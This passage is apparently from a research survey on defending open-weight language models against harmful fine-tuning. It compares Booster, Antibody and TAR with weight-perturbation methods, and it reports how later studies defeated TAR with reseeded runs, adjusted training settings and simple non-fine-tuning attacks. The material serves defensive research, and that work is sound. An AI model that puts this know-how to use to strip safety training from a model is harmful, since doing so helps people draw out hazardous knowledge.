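Booster delays the damage by roughly 2,000 updates, a good result for simulating a single step, but doesn't prevent it. Accuracy on the sentiment task doesn't fall. The protection varies with the fine-tuning task, and when the customer's data consisted of general instructions, harmful answers fell only from 40.7% to 36.7%.

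*Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) shows that Booster's update is a special case of flattening the harmful loss, with a constant weight on the penalty. Antibody instead adjusts that weight at every step. On Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on mathematics problems with 20% harmful data, the flattening step alone cut harmful answers from 23.9% to 13.0%. Booster reached 9.1% in the same setting, so the adjustable weight gave no visible advantage.

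The full method reached 1.2%, and most of the further gain came from a different idea, reweighting the fine-tuning examples. Giving less influence to examples that the model is more likely to refuse than to answer lowered the figure to 4.4%. The last step, which is the closest to AWP, trains the model to refuse even at weights shifted toward harmful answers. But the reweighting works only if the defender runs the fine-tuning, since someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out. Nguyen and colleagues also found that Booster's protection weakened quickly with longer training or a higher learning rate.

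Fine-tuning a language model on harmless data can make it refuse fewer harmful requests. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that using an adaptive form of SAM during such fine-tuning delayed the loss of safety on small data sets but became less effective at 5,000 examples. Low-rank adapters, which restrict how the weights can change, behaved similarly.

### TAR and the attacks that defeated it

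TAR replaces the single step with a simulated attack of 64 fine-tuning steps. Like AWP, it treats the resulting change in the weights as a constant when it computes the gradient, and applies that gradient to the original weights.

The choice of $L_{\text{resist}}$ mattered. Tamirisa and colleagues first trained the model to raise the attacker's loss, but the model learned to make that loss explode in the first few steps, after which the attacker recovered. They had more success with a loss that makes the attacked model's predictions on hazardous material as uncertain as possible, because the predictions eventually stayed uncertain throughout the simulated attack.

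Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The undefended model scored 70.5% on the WMDP biology questions. With TAR, it scored 28.1% before the attacks and 35.2% on average after them, compared with 61.3% after the attacks for the best earlier method. TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score from 67.3% to 54.7%. It did much less for refusals, where the average success rate of adversarial prompts after fine-tuning fell only from 72.5% to 63.9%. They also acknowledged that some attacks using low-rank adapters succeeded.

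*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) found that TAR's main result did not hold up. It repeated three of the original attacks on an updated model released by the TAR team, running each five times and changing only the random seed. The best run of each attack recovered more than 60% accuracy. In the original tests, two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had reached about 45%. An attacker needs only one success, so an average over runs overstates the protection.

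Qi and colleagues also found that some attacks had failed because the gradients were extremely large at the start of fine-tuning, which disrupted the attacker's first updates. TAR had apparently made the loss around the model steep, the reverse of what Booster aims for, but small changes to common training settings were enough to overcome this. TAR's side effects were also worse than the original tests suggested. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and the model often answered harmless biology questions with nonsense.

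Training against a weight perturbation modelled on fine-tuning may also fail to protect a model from other kinds of attack. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested TAR and one other safeguard against two simple attacks that involve no fine-tuning. Attack success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, although TAR held up better than the other safeguard. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports the same weakness in a different set of models. These attacks draw on harmful knowledge that the models still hold, and making refusals harder to train away doesn't remove that knowledge.

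### Adversarial prompts

For resistance to adversarial prompts, the direct counterpart of AWP would be easy to write down. Let $e_i$ be the embeddings of a harmful prompt and $y_i$ a refusal. Training would minimize

$$\max_{v}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{d_i}\;\ell\big(f_{w+v}(e_i + d_i),\, y_i\big)$$

with small limits on the embedding shifts $d_i$ and the shared weight shift $v$. Researchers tried this combination on BERT-type classifiers in 2022, with mixed results. For models that generate text, the inner half is an active field and the outer half is almost absent.

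Recent work on the inner half studies attacks on embeddings and hidden activations. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) examines why shifting embeddings should help against attackers who have to use real words. For a simplified transformer, it derives a bound on the error under attack that falls as the embedding shifts used in training grow. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, also shift embeddings and give more influence to the examples on which the attack works best. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) instead attacks hidden activations in classifiers built from language models. None of these methods appears to include an adversarial weight shift.

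The closest match to AWP in the fine-tuning of large language models is in models that process both images and text. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), which covers robust fine-tuning of these models, describes AWP with both its input and weight perturbations, but the input attack alters the image.

Fan and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that weight perturbation can protect language models against input attacks. They used an automated search to find prompts that would draw out unlearned biology knowledge. These prompts recovered much of it from the model trained with NPO alone but none from the models that added SAM or random noise, although no model had been trained against input attacks. NPO alone had hardly changed the first few words of the model's answers. Adding SAM or random noise changed those words too, so the attacker had less of the original answer to start from.

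This is more encouraging than the image results, where SAM alone helped only against very small attacks. But the search relies on gradients, and a flat loss can make such a search fail without making the model safer, as happened with PGD on some image classifiers. Testing with prompts written by people, or found without gradients, would help show whether the model is actually safer.

### Accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning

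Sharpness-aware fine-tuning brings small gains in accuracy. *EFlat-LoRA* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combined it with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave the pretrained weights fixed and train a small addition to them. On GLUE, a collection of language tasks, the method raised the average score of RoBERTa-large by 1.0 point over ordinary LoRA and by 0.5 over fine-tuning all the weights. It also improved a larger model that handles images and text by 1.0 and 1.5 points on two visual question-answering tasks.

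These are scores on ordinary inputs, so they provide no evidence about robustness or about safety after further fine-tuning.

### Cost and low-rank adapters

An extra pass adds little computation to adversarial training on images, but it doubles the computation of ordinary fine-tuning. The program also has to keep either the shift or a copy of the original weights, which takes 16 GB for a model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each. *LORENZA* (2025) counts four matrices in memory for each weight matrix under an adaptive form of SAM: the weights, two running averages and the shift. Dropping the shift would therefore save a quarter of that memory.

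Booster needs three passes per update. It increased safety training time from 0.54 to 1.86 hours and memory use from 49.3 to 57.9 GB. The developer does this training only once, and later fine-tuning by customers takes no longer than before. TAR needs far more computation because each simulated attack takes 64 steps.

Low-rank adapters reduce the memory problem. LoRA adds the product $BA$ of two thin matrices to a weight matrix $W$ and trains only $A$ and $B$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 32, $A$ and $B$ together have 262,144 entries instead of 16.8 million, so storing a shift to them takes one sixty-fourth of the space. Computing the worst shift still requires a second pass, which *Flat-LoRA* (2024) avoids by adding random noise to the full weights instead. On Llama 2-7B, this added 0.12 GB of memory and 11 minutes to a run of about seven and a half hours, with accuracy equal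 to or better than SAM's.

Adapters also have the scaling problem found in ReLU networks, because multiplying $B$ by 10 and dividing $A$ by 10 leaves the model unchanged. AWP's relative limit would solve this, but LoRA usually starts with $B$ at zero, where a limit proportional to the norm of $B$ leaves no room to perturb it.

The more serious restriction for safety is that shifting $A$ and $B$ can move the full weights in only a small fraction of the possible directions. Huang and colleagues used adapters for both the defence and the attack, so their tests don't show how well Booster would defend against an attacker who retrains every weight.
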